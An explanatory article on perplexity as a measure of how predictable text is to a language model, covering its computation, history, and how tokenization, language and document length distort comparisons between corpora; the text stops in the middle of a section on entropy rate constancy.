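# Perplexity as a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, and its limits for comparing corpora

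## What perplexity measures and how it is computed

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The higher the probabilities it assigns to the pieces that actually come next, the lower the text's perplexity under that model. The smallest possible value is 1, for a text in which the model predicted every piece with complete certainty, and there is no largest value.

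Speech recognition engineers introduced perplexity in the 1970s, and language model developers still use it as a standard test score. Researchers also use it to compare bodies of text (corpora), such as web pages and encyclopedia articles, by running the same model on both.

### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model's tokenizer, a fixed procedure, first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model takes the tokens so far, called the context, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In today's neural networks, the last layer computes one score per vocabulary entry, and a rescaling step turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the context "So long and thanks for" as an example. Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of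 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, which leaves almost nothing for the rest of the vocabulary.

A chatbot would now pick one of these tokens, add it to the context and repeat. When scoring an existing text, the software instead looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, adds that token to the context and moves on, even if the model assigned another token a higher probability. If the text continues with "all", the software records 0.44 at this position, and if it continues with "that", it records 0.08. A model used this way is called the scoring model.

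Multiplying the recorded probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

This product shrinks with every token and soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so programs add up logarithms instead. The negative logarithm of one token's probability is the token's surprisal:

$$s_i=-\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\ \text{bits}.$$

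A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. A probability of one half gives 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. Surprisal is in bits when computed with the base-2 logarithm and in nats when computed with the natural logarithm, and 1 bit equals about 0.693 nats.

Mean surprisal is the average over the text. Papers also call it cross-entropy, loss or log-perplexity:

$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i.$$

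Perplexity reverses the logarithm:

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{H\ \text{(in bits)}}=e^{H\ \text{(in nats)}}=P(x_1,\dots,x_N)^{-1/N}.$$

Take a text of four tokens to which the scoring model gave the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3 | 2.079 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 3 | 2.079 |
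| Total | | 9 | 6.238 |
| Mean | | 2.25 | 1.560 |

The perplexity is $2^{2.25}$, or about 4.76, and $e^{1.560}$ gives the same value. It can also be computed from the probability of the whole text, which is 1/512, by taking the fourth root of 512.

The choice of unit doesn't affect perplexity as long as the base of the power matches the base of the logarithm, but the two are easy to mix up. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* (2019) notes that common machine learning libraries such as PyTorch compute the loss with natural logarithms because that is faster. A printed loss of 2.25 is therefore normally in nats and means a perplexity of about 9.5. Raising 2 to that power instead gives about 4.8, roughly half the correct value.

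Perplexity takes a few lines of code to calculate. The library described in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* returns the mean surprisal of a text as the loss, and the user takes the exponential to get the perplexity. The library does not score the first token it receives, since no context precedes it, so a text of 500 tokens yields 499 surprisals. According to the documentation, the measure applies only to models that predict from left to right. It is not well defined for models such as BERT, which fill in gaps using the words on both sides.

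### A number of equally likely options

Suppose a model gives each of eight candidates for the next token a probability of 1/8. The surprisal is 3 bits whichever candidate occurs, and the perplexity is 8. People therefore read perplexity as a number of equally likely options per token. A perplexity of 4.76 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among slightly fewer than five equally likely options.

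One baseline for perplexity is a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary. Its perplexity on any text equals the number of tokens in that vocabulary. For OLMo 2 1B, a model used in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), this would be 100,278, or 16.6 bits per token.

The comparison to a fair die is misleading when a model's predictions are uneven, as real ones are, because perplexity doesn't measure how often the model's top guess is right. In a 2014 blog post, *perplexity versus error rate for language modeling*, the language researcher Hal Daumé III built a model with a perplexity of 236.4 and counted how often its most probable word was correct. It was correct about a quarter of the time, whereas a guess at the roll of a fair 236-sided die would be correct about 0.4% of the time. Many words in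 a text are easy to predict, and a model can do well on those while a minority of hard words accounts for most of the surprisal.

One improbable token can raise perplexity sharply. If the last token in the four-token example had a probability of 1/1024 instead of 1/8, its surprisal would be 10 bits instead of 3. The total would rise from 9 bits to 16, the mean from 2.25 to 4, and the perplexity from 4.76 to 16, even though the other three predictions are unchanged. If any token has probability zero, the perplexity is infinite.

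The same difference in perplexity can correspond to different changes in mean surprisal, because each extra bit of mean surprisal doubles the perplexity. An increase from 10 to 20 is a full bit per token, while an increase from 100 to 110 is only about 0.14 bits.

### Surprisal as the length of a code

The bits in these formulas are the same bits that measure the size of a computer file. A method called arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress the text, and the compressed length is almost exactly the total surprisal.

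The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice of the token that actually occurs, divides that slice among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. In the four-token example, the slice narrows to 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64, then 1/512. The message can be any binary fraction that identifies the final slice, and identifying a slice 1/512 wide takes about nine binary digits, because 512 is $2^9$. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) gives a formula for the code's length, by which the message takes 10 bits, one more than the ideal 9. That overhead does not grow with the text, so a text of a thousand tokens at 2.25 bits each would take roughly 281 bytes.

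Training a model to lower its mean surprisal is therefore the same as training it to compress text, as Delétang and colleagues stress. But the receiver needs an identical copy of the model to decode the message, and a large model takes up far more space than most texts, so *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) counts both the model and the coded text in the full description of a text. Perplexity reflects only the coded text, so a huge model and a tiny one that make the same predictions get the same score.

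### From a guessing game to speech recognition

The link between prediction and compression is older than any of these models. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon published a method for estimating how much information a letter of English carries, using human subjects. In his *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, a person guesses an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space counting as a 27th letter, and is told the correct letter after a wrong guess. In one trial, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. The errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in the most ways.

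Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash in place of each letter the subject had guessed correctly. This loses no information, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses at the same points, could restore the original from the reduced text. The twin corresponds to the receiver's copy of the model in arithmetic coding.

In a second version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of attempts. Of 102 letters, the subject got 79 on the first attempt and 8 on the second, and only 8 took more than five. From such counts Shannon derived lower and upper limits for the entropy of English, meaning the unpredictability that would remain even if the predictor knew the true probabilities. For a reader who has seen about a hundred letters of the passage, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, which is a perplexity of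 between 1.5 and 2.5 options per letter, out of 27.

The term perplexity came from a group at IBM that was building speech recognizers. Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker (1977), in a short conference abstract titled *Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks*, had a practical problem. Laboratories tested their recognizers on different tasks, each with its own vocabulary and its own grammar, and needed some way to say which task was harder. Vocabulary size was an obvious candidate. So was the branching factor, the number of words that the grammar allows at each point. The abstract reports counterexamples to both and proposes perplexity as a better measure of "equivalent choice". Its figures for three tasks of the time make the case quickly:

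| Task | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |

CMU-AIX05 has four times the vocabulary of IBM-Raleigh and nearly five times its branching factor, but a lower perplexity. This can happen because a grammar may permit 35 words at a point where only a few are at all likely.

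So perplexity was first used to measure how difficult tasks were, and only later became the usual measure of models. According to the 1977 abstract, it had "certain weaknesses" even in its first role. A later table of speech recognition results, *Performance vs. Perplexity*, shows one of them. Articles from the Wall Street Journal had a perplexity of 200 to 250, and recognizers got about 15% of the words wrong. Conversational speech had a perplexity of only 100 to 150, but the error rate was 30%. According to the table, most of the difficulty comes from words that sound alike and could easily replace each other, and perplexity doesn't take sound into account.

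### One number for a text and a model together

Jelinek's textbook *Statistical Methods for Speech Recognition* (1997) has a chapter called "The complexity of tasks – the quality of language models". The same formula, perplexity, measures both, since it can compare the complexity of different texts under one model or the quality of different models on one text.

Model developers usually compare models on the same text. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports results for three simple models trained on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and tested on another 1.5 million words from the same newspaper. A model that ignores context had a perplexity of 962, one that uses the preceding word had 170, and one that uses the two preceding words had 109. Because the text was the same each time, the differences must come from the models. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for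 the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) proposed a well-known collection of printed English as a common test for the whole field and reported a first result of 1.75 bits per character.

The alternative is to fix the model and change the text, for example by scoring two corpora with the same model to see which has the higher perplexity. This use is the main subject of the sections that follow. Its results are harder to interpret than those of the developers' test, because the model's training can make one of the texts easier for it to predict.

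Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the text "red red red red blue". Model A gives each word a probability of 1/3. Model B, trained on text full of "red", gives "red" 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. We can add to their example a model C, trained on text full of "blue", which gives "blue" 0.8, and a second text, "blue blue blue blue red".

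| Scoring model | "red red red red blue" | "blue blue blue blue red" |
|---|---|---|
| A (no preference) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| B (mostly red) | 1.89 | 6.60 |
| C (mostly blue) | 6.60 | 1.89 |

Reading down a column compares models, and reading along a row compares texts. Under A the two texts are equally predictable. Under B the blue text has more than three times the perplexity of the red one, and under C the order is reversed. The texts have not changed, and by any ordinary standard they are equally simple. There is no such thing as the perplexity of a text on its own, only its perplexity under some particular model. (The value of 6.60 is also more than the number of words in the language. A model that puts most of its probability on the wrong word does worse than a fair die.)

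With real corpora, too, high surprisal can come from the entropy of the source or from the model's divergence from it. Scheibner and colleagues replayed Shannon's game with language models in place of people. Under OLMo 2 1B, poems had clearly higher surprisal than either general web text or Wikipedia articles. The researchers could not say whether this reflects something about poetry or the relationship between poetry and the models' training data. Shannon had noticed a similar pattern in 1951, when people generally did somewhat worse at predicting poetry, newspapers and scientific writing than ordinary literary prose. Verse may well be inherently less predictable, but the agreement between the two results doesn't prove it, because the guesses of Shannon's subjects could also have depended on what they had read.

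A high perplexity does not show that a poem is badly written. The formula uses only the probabilities of tokens, so a common falsehood can easily have a lower perplexity than an unfamiliar truth, and a page that repeats one dull sentence fifty times will have a lower perplexity than almost any other text. Nor does perplexity measure how hard a text is for a human to read. A list of random digits is easy to read, but no predictor can achieve an expected perplexity below 10 per digit. A dense legal clause that appears word for word in thousands of contracts may have a perplexity close to 1, even though most people would need to read it twice.

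## Counting by token, character or byte

Perplexity is an average per token, and tokens vary in length. Two corpora of a million characters each can contain very different numbers of tokens, even if the same model scores both. The corpus with more tokens often has the lower perplexity because its total surprisal is spread over more tokens.

### How a tokenizer cuts a text

Most current models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes step by step. A program splits a large sample of text into bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. It might merge "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". The software tokenizes a new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

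The vocabulary therefore fills up with strings that were frequent in the sample. A common English word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "exoskeleton", which becomes "ex", "os", "kel" and "eton". Misspellings, unfamiliar names, long numbers, computer code and text in languages that were scarce in the sample also tend to break into short pieces.

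*Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) measured these differences for seven tokenizers and 100 languages. The tokenizer of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model from 2025, produces about 1.3 tokens per word in English and 1.7 in German. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produces 7.5 tokens per word in Hindi. Its tokens cover an average of 1.7 bytes of Hindi, less than one letter, while those of Google's Gemma 3 cover 9.3 bytes, or about three letters. On computer code, GPT-2's tokenizer lags three newer ones by 29 to 51% in bytes per token. GPT-2 therefore distorts a comparison of code with English prose more than a recent model does.

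### Lower perplexity, more bits

Suppose "exoskeleton" has a surprisal of 12 bits in some sentence. If the word is one token, that token has all 12 bits. If it is split into "ex", "os", "kel" and "eton", most of the surprisal falls on the first token, because the earlier tokens leave few likely options for the later ones. The four surprisals might be 9, 2, 0.7 and 0.3 bits. They still add up to 12, so the word is as hard to predict as before, but the mean is now 3 bits per token and the perplexity over this one word falls from 4,096 to 8.

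The same thing can happen to whole corpora. In the following invented example, one model scores corpus A, which is ordinary prose, and corpus B, which is full of names and unusual spellings.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per token | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Bits per token | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| Tokens in 12,000 characters | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Total bits for 12,000 characters | 8,000 | 9,600 |
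| Bits per character | 0.67 | 0.80 |

B has a much lower perplexity than A, but the model needs 20% more bits per character to encode it. The two measures rank the corpora differently because B's tokens are 37.5% shorter than A's, while their mean surprisal is only 25% lower. If B's tokens had averaged 2 bits instead of 2.4, both corpora would have averaged 0.67 bits per character, and the difference in perplexity would have come entirely from the tokenizer.

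Real texts can produce far more extreme cases. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports how GPT-2, which was trained on English text, scored the same sentences in four languages. The last column of the table below is calculated from the paper's figures by dividing the total surprisal by the mean.

| Language | Perplexity | Total surprisal per sentence (nats) | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.77 | 99 | about 25 |
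| Chinese | 32.83 | 278 | about 80 |
| Arabic | 12.22 | 251 | about 100 |
| Russian | 9.45 | 249 | about 110 |

GPT-2's perplexity per token on Russian is a fifth of its perplexity on English, even though it has learned very little Russian. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, it was right 97% of the time in English and 43% in Russian, where guessing would give about 50%. The tokenizer split the Russian sentences almost into single letters, and the next letter has so few plausible options that even a poor predictor gives each token a low surprisal. But the Russian sentences have more than four times as many tokens, so their total surprisal is two and a half times that of the English sentences.

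The same paper describes an experiment that separates the effect of the tokenizer from that of the language. It used 50 small models, five vocabulary sizes for each of ten languages, all trained on translations of the same material. The models with the smallest vocabularies had the lowest perplexity regardless of language, because a small vocabulary splits a text into more tokens.

### Converting between the units

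The remedy is to divide total surprisal by something that the tokenizer cannot change, such as the number of characters or bytes. If $S$ is the total surprisal of a text in bits, then

$$\text{bits per token}=\frac{S}{\text{tokens}}=\log_2(\text{perplexity}),$$

$$\text{bits per character}=\frac{S}{\text{characters}}=\frac{\log_2(\text{perplexity})}{\text{characters per token}},$$

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{S}{\text{bytes}}=\frac{\log_2(\text{perplexity})}{\text{bytes per token}}.$$

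A loss in nats has to be converted to bits before it can be reported as bits per character or bits per byte. These two measures are almost equal for plain English text, because nearly every character takes one byte.

Any of these can be converted back into a perplexity, but the result depends so heavily on the unit that a perplexity without one is close to meaningless. Corpus A has a perplexity of 1.59 per character and 9.2 per token. The Gradient quotes a formula for perplexity per word, 2 to the power of (5.6 times the bits per character), for a dataset whose words average 5.6 characters. With words of that length, corpus A would have a perplexity of 13.3 per word and corpus B 22.3.

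The conversions also require tokens that preserve every character. Older models often replaced rare words with a single "unknown" symbol, and *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) points out that replacing more words improves the perplexity but makes the model less useful. Some newer tokenizers also alter or drop characters. For two of these, *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) warns that bits per byte is no longer the length of a code from which a receiver could restore the original text. Smaller mismatches are easy to avoid. For instance, if a program doesn't score the first token of each text, the character count should exclude that token's characters.

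### The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark

Developers who compare models on one text have the same problem, since each family of models has its own tokenizer. Taylor and McCoy, in a post on the Alignment Forum, propose a correction that they call the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark. It takes a model's total surprisal and divides it by the number of tokens that a reference tokenizer makes of the same text. If the reference produces $n_A$ tokens and the model's own tokenizer produces $n_B$,

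$$\text{normalised perplexity}=\text{perplexity}^{\,n_B/n_A}.$$

They tested 18 models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 as the reference. It cut the text into 288,768 tokens. The tokenizer of the Mixtral models needed 13.8% more, and the others fell in between, apart from Llama 4's, which needed very slightly fewer. Four of the results show what the correction can do:

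| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Normalised perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 288,768 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 299,008 | 6.26 | 6.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |

Before the correction, Qwen 3 30B-A3B had a lower perplexity than Llama 3.1 8B, and Mixtral 8x7B had a much lower one than Gemma 3 27B. The correction reversed both rankings. Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity changed the most, by 21.6%. The larger Mixtral 8x22B uses the same tokenizer, but its perplexity changed by only 16.3%, because the token ratio is an exponent and has a bigger effect on a higher perplexity. For the same reason, the correction raised the perplexity of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the weakest model in the test, by 9.8%, although that model used only 3.5% more tokens.

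The arithmetic is sound, and it ranks the models as bits per byte would, because every total is for the same text. The size of the effect is less certain, because Taylor and McCoy used a single English dataset, and the corrections could be much larger on text that some of the tokenizers handle badly.

Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing*, used a similar fixed count when they compared models with human reading times. They added up the surprisals of each word's tokens to get the word's surprisal, and calculated every model's perplexity over the same 60,916 words and punctuation marks.

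A reference tokenizer is less useful for comparing two corpora, because it has its own set of frequent strings and would also cut one corpus into longer pieces than the other. If Llama 3's tokenizer were the reference for corpora A and B, the prose would probably still have the longer tokens. Counting words has a similar weakness, because technical writing has longer words than chat, and some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, do not put spaces between words. Characters and bytes are safer units for comparing corpora in the same language.

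### One text, several tokenizations

Total surprisal is slightly too high, because a text can usually be split into tokens in more than one way and scoring software counts only the split that the tokenizer produces. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab". The word "cab" can be one token, or "ca" and "b", or "c" and "ab", or three single letters. A model gives some probability to each split, and the true probability of the word is the sum of these probabilities.

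The number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length, so nobody can sum the probabilities of every split of a long document. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling. Including the non-standard splits lowered GPT-2's bits per character by 0.30% on news and 0.45% on Wikipedia articles, but by 1.56% on tweets and 1.99% on transcripts of speeches. Rare, long words such as "temnospondyls" had the most probability outside the standard split. For the multilingual model BLOOM, the reduction was 0.10% in French and 1.31% in Basque, a language BLOOM had seen far less of.

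Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue that evaluations should always sum a text's probability over its possible tokenisations. They trained their English model on news. Summing made almost no difference on other news articles, but on abstracts of scientific papers it reduced perplexity from 179.2 to about 175.9. This is a 1.9% reduction in perplexity, but only about 0.4% in mean surprisal.

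Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, consider the standard version a reasonable approximation, since models learn from standard tokenizations and assign them most of the probability. The error hardly matters for a gap like the 20% between corpora A and B. But the error is larger for unfamiliar text, so it does not cancel out when corpora are compared, and a 1% difference between news and tweets could come from it alone.

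### Characters and bytes across languages

Bits per byte works well as long as both corpora are in the same language and script. Nearly all software stores text as UTF-8, which uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter or a digit and up to four for other characters. According to *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), Arabic takes about two bytes per character, and Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean take about three. Even in English, a curly quotation mark takes three bytes and a straight one takes one, so a corpus with typeset punctuation has slightly more bytes for the same words.

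Languages also need different numbers of characters to express the same thing. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) combines this effect with the difference in bytes per character in a measure called the byte premium. This is the number of bytes a language needs for some content divided by the number English needs, calculated from translated texts. Japanese characters take three times as many bytes as English letters, but Japanese needs only about half as many characters, so its premium is 1.32.

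The premium matters because a larger number of bytes lowers the bits per byte. Suppose that a text in English has 1 bit per byte, and that its translations have exactly the same total surprisal:

| Language | Byte premium | Bits per byte of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| Japanese | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Russian | 1.82 | 0.55 |
| Hindi | 2.37 | 0.42 |
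| Georgian | 4.34 | 0.23 |
| Burmese | 5.10 | 0.20 |

Burmese would look five times as predictable as English without being any easier for the model. Most of the extra bytes are redundant. When Arnett and colleagues compressed the texts with gzip, an ordinary compression program, a premium of 4.0 shrank to about 1.7. A good language model should likewise predict most of the extra bytes easily, so they add a lot to the denominator but little to the total surprisal.

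Retraining the tokenizer on the languages being compared does not remove differences in length. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026) reports that identical content still differed in length across thirteen languages and five scripts, whether measured in bytes or in tokens from tokenizers trained on matched text.

Counting by character is no better. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a word spelled "puč" in Czech and "Putsch" in German. If a model needs 12 bits for the word in both languages, it scores 4 bits per character in Czech and 2 in German. The effect is largest for Chinese, because each character carries so much information. In *Apples to Apples?*, BLOOM's scores for Chinese were the worst of four languages both per character and per byte, although Chinese was the second-largest language in its training data. BLOOM's best language by perplexity was Russian,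 which was not in its training data.

### Scoring translations of the same content

Researchers who want to compare languages therefore tend to score translations of the same text and compare the total surprisal of each sentence, or divide that total by a number that is the same for every language. Cotterell and colleagues did this with the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages, dividing each total by the number of characters in the English version. French looked easier to predict than English when each was divided by its own character count, at 0.78 bits per character against 0.85. Dividing by the English count raised French to 0.92, above English, because the French sentences are longer.

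However, two sentences with the same meaning can have different probabilities. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) compares about 2,000 English news sentences with four German versions of each, two translations and two free paraphrases. For about half of the sentences, the English score fell between the German scores, so which language looked easier depended on the German version chosen. Averages over whole sets were more consistent, and all four German sets had a lower mean surprisal than the English set. The order became inconsistent only when the researchers made one set from the easiest German version of each sentence and another from the hardest.

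*Apples to Apples?* answers that paraphrases are a poor test because they often differ in meaning. For example, "Can you play chess?" might be a question about whether there is a board. The paper repeats the experiment using only translations and measuring total surprisal, which Poelman and de Lhoneux had not used for this test. English then scored lower than German whichever translations went into the set, even with the most predictable German version of every sentence. The ranking became stable at around 500 sentences. This is a good reason to trust totals from large sets of ordinary translations, although the evidence comes from one pair of languages. With only a handful of sentences, either language can still score lower.

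A difference in totals is harder to interpret. As Mielke and colleagues explain, a translation with higher surprisal either contains more information or is in a language that the model predicts less well. Cotterell and colleagues had found that languages with many word endings, such as Finnish, were harder for their models to predict. A year later, Mielke and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, tried to confirm this with better models on the parliamentary proceedings and 106 Bibles in 62 languages. The correlation with word endings disappeared, and Finnish was much easier to predict than before. The ranking also depended on whether the models predicted single characters or longer pieces of words. German was the hardest language either way, but almost all the others changed places.

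## Why longer texts tend to score lower

Bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer but not for document length. When a scoring model starts on a document, it has no context, so its first predictions are poor. A thousand tokens later, the context contains the subject, the style and the names, and most tokens are easier to predict. The hard-to-predict opening makes up a larger share of the average in a short document than in a long one. Short documents therefore tend to have a higher perplexity, even when the writing is no less predictable.

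### Three documents from the same source

In an invented example, the surprisal of the token at position $k$ is

$$s(k)=2.5+\frac{3}{\sqrt{k}}\ \text{nats}.$$

Three documents differ only in length, and their surprisal follows exactly the same curve. The first token has a surprisal of 5.5 nats, the 25th has 3.1 and the 400th has 2.65. Surprisal keeps falling towards 2.5 nats but never reaches it.

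| Length in tokens | Surprisal of the last token (nats) | Mean surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.10 | 3.537 | 34.4 |
| 400 | 2.65 | 2.789 | 16.3 |
| 4,000 | 2.55 | 2.594 | 13.4 |

The shortest document has more than two and a half times the perplexity of the longest, even though all three have the same surprisals in their first 25 tokens. Cutting the longest document off after 25 tokens would raise its perplexity from 13.4 to 34.4 without changing the model's predictions. The last 25 tokens of that document, scored with the preceding 3,975 in context, have a perplexity of only 12.8.

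Mean surprisal falls more slowly than the surprisal of each new token, because the less predictable early tokens stay in the average. At 400 tokens, the newest token is 0.15 nats above the floor, while the mean is 0.29 nats above it. Perplexity therefore keeps falling with length for some time after new tokens have stopped getting much easier to predict.

Differences in length can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the 25-token document came from a more predictable source, with surprisal 0.3 nats lower at every position. Its perplexity would be about 25, still nearly twice that of the 4,000-token document.

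### What the model learns from the opening

Surprisal falls over the course of a text partly because the earlier tokens give the model evidence about what kind of text it is. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) illustrates this with coin tosses. A model is trained on tosses of a great many coins, whose biases are spread evenly between "always heads" and "always tails". It then predicts the tosses of one coin without being told which coin it is. By the paper's formula, the expected surprisal is 0.693 nats on the first toss, 0.539 after ten tosses and 0.505 after a hundred, and it approaches 0.5. The coin's bias stays the same throughout, but surprisal falls because the earlier tosses reveal that bias.

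Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, compared ordinary GPT-2 with versions that had received extra training on the same collection of articles. The extra training lowered surprisal most at the beginning of an article. They attribute this to the ordinary model having to infer the type of text from context, while the versions with extra training are already adapted to news articles.

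In one experiment, giving the model an article's title before the article made surprisal much lower in the first words, but after 100 words the title made very little difference. Stripping titles from a corpus before scoring could therefore noticeably raise the perplexity of 60-word news items while hardly affecting long features from the same newspaper.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that larger models predicted better at every position except the first, where a model has no context and can do no better than know how often documents begin with each token. The larger models also improved more quickly over the early tokens, so the size of the length effect depends on the scoring model.

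### How far the decline continues

In December 2025, Scheibner and colleagues published measurements of this decline over much longer stretches of text. They scored web pages from the public C4 collection with four models: OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they had trained themselves. For each model, they averaged the surprisal at each position over 30,000 pages and converted the results to bits per character. They used only pages long enough to fill the whole range, so the same pages contributed to the early and late positions. Otherwise, the late positions would represent only long documents, which may differ from short ones in other ways.

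Surprisal kept falling for all four models up to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, without levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, the results from three of the models matched almost perfectly. Surprisal fell a little more slowly for the fourth, the researchers' own model, which was trained on at least a hundred times less data. Results differed most between models in the first 100 characters, so the choice of scoring model is likely to matter more for short texts than for long ones.

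As the context grew, the model predicted a larger share of tokens with near certainty, which accounted for about half of the decline. The other half came from gradual improvement on the remaining tokens.

To check whether the decline came only from the models, the researchers also looked for long-range patterns in the text by counting pairs of characters. In both C4 and Wikipedia, characters thousands of positions apart were still slightly related. The relationship was weaker in Wikipedia and seemed to drop off faster beyond 1,000 characters. Wikipedia's surprisal also fell more slowly at long range. The size of the effect depends on the kind of text, so no single correction for length can suit every corpus.

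The surprisal of poetry seemed to reach a plateau while that of web pages and Wikipedia was still falling. But the researchers scored poetry only up to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters, and the other texts up to 4,096 tokens, or about 19,000. They also had only 6,220 stretches of poetry, compared with more than 60,000 of each other kind of text. Most poems are much shorter than 8,000 characters, so a stretch of that length may well span several. The end of one poem probably helps little in predicting the start of the next, which could produce a plateau even if surprisal falls steadily within each poem.

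*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) extends the result to 500 books and 500 scientific papers, scored with four models. Mean surprisal fell smoothly as the context grew 4,096-fold, with no sign of a plateau.

### Hilberg's conjecture

Shannon took the results of his guessing game to mean that the entropy of English stops falling after about 100 characters of context. In 1990, the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg concluded from the same data that it might never level off. He proposed that the new information per character falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of characters already seen.

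The invented curve above has the same shape plus a floor of 2.5 nats. Under Hilberg's conjecture there is no floor, so the surprisal of an ideal predictor would fall towards zero, and its perplexity on an extremely long text would approach 1. The total information would still grow, but only with the square root of the length, so a book four times as long would contain about twice as much information.

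Scheibner and colleagues report that their curves are consistent with a surprisal that eventually falls to zero, but decline much more slowly than Hilberg's formula predicts. In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, De Giuli (2026) fitted the same curves with a theory that includes a floor. The theory treats the context as evidence about which grammatical rules a document uses, much as the earlier tosses are evidence about the coin. The fitted floors were between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character for C4, 0.69 for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry.

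These fits show that most of the data are compatible with a floor, but not that a floor exists. De Giuli read the data points off the published graphs and adjusted some of the fits by hand. For Llama and Qwen, the measured surprisal was still falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where the fitted curve had nearly levelled off. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, describes the question as open. The question can't be settled from a model's surprisal, which gives only an upper limit on the entropy of the source. If a curve levels off, it may be because the model is failing to use distant context.

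Perplexity keeps falling as context grows, through the longest contexts anyone has tested. The effect becomes much smaller at greater lengths, but there is no known length beyond which it disappears, so document length can still affect comparisons between corpora of long texts.

### Do later sentences carry more information?

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that, for an ideal predictor, more context can never make a token harder to predict on average. But this applies only to predicting the same token with more or less context. A document's 500th token might be inherently harder to predict than its fifth, and if later tokens were sufficiently harder, surprisal would not fall with position at all.

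Genzel and Charniak proposed in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2002) that these two effects cancel out. Information is sent most efficiently through a noisy channel at a constant rate, and they suggested that writers do roughly this. If so, the average surprisal per word, given everything before it, should be the same in the first sentence of an article as in the twentieth.

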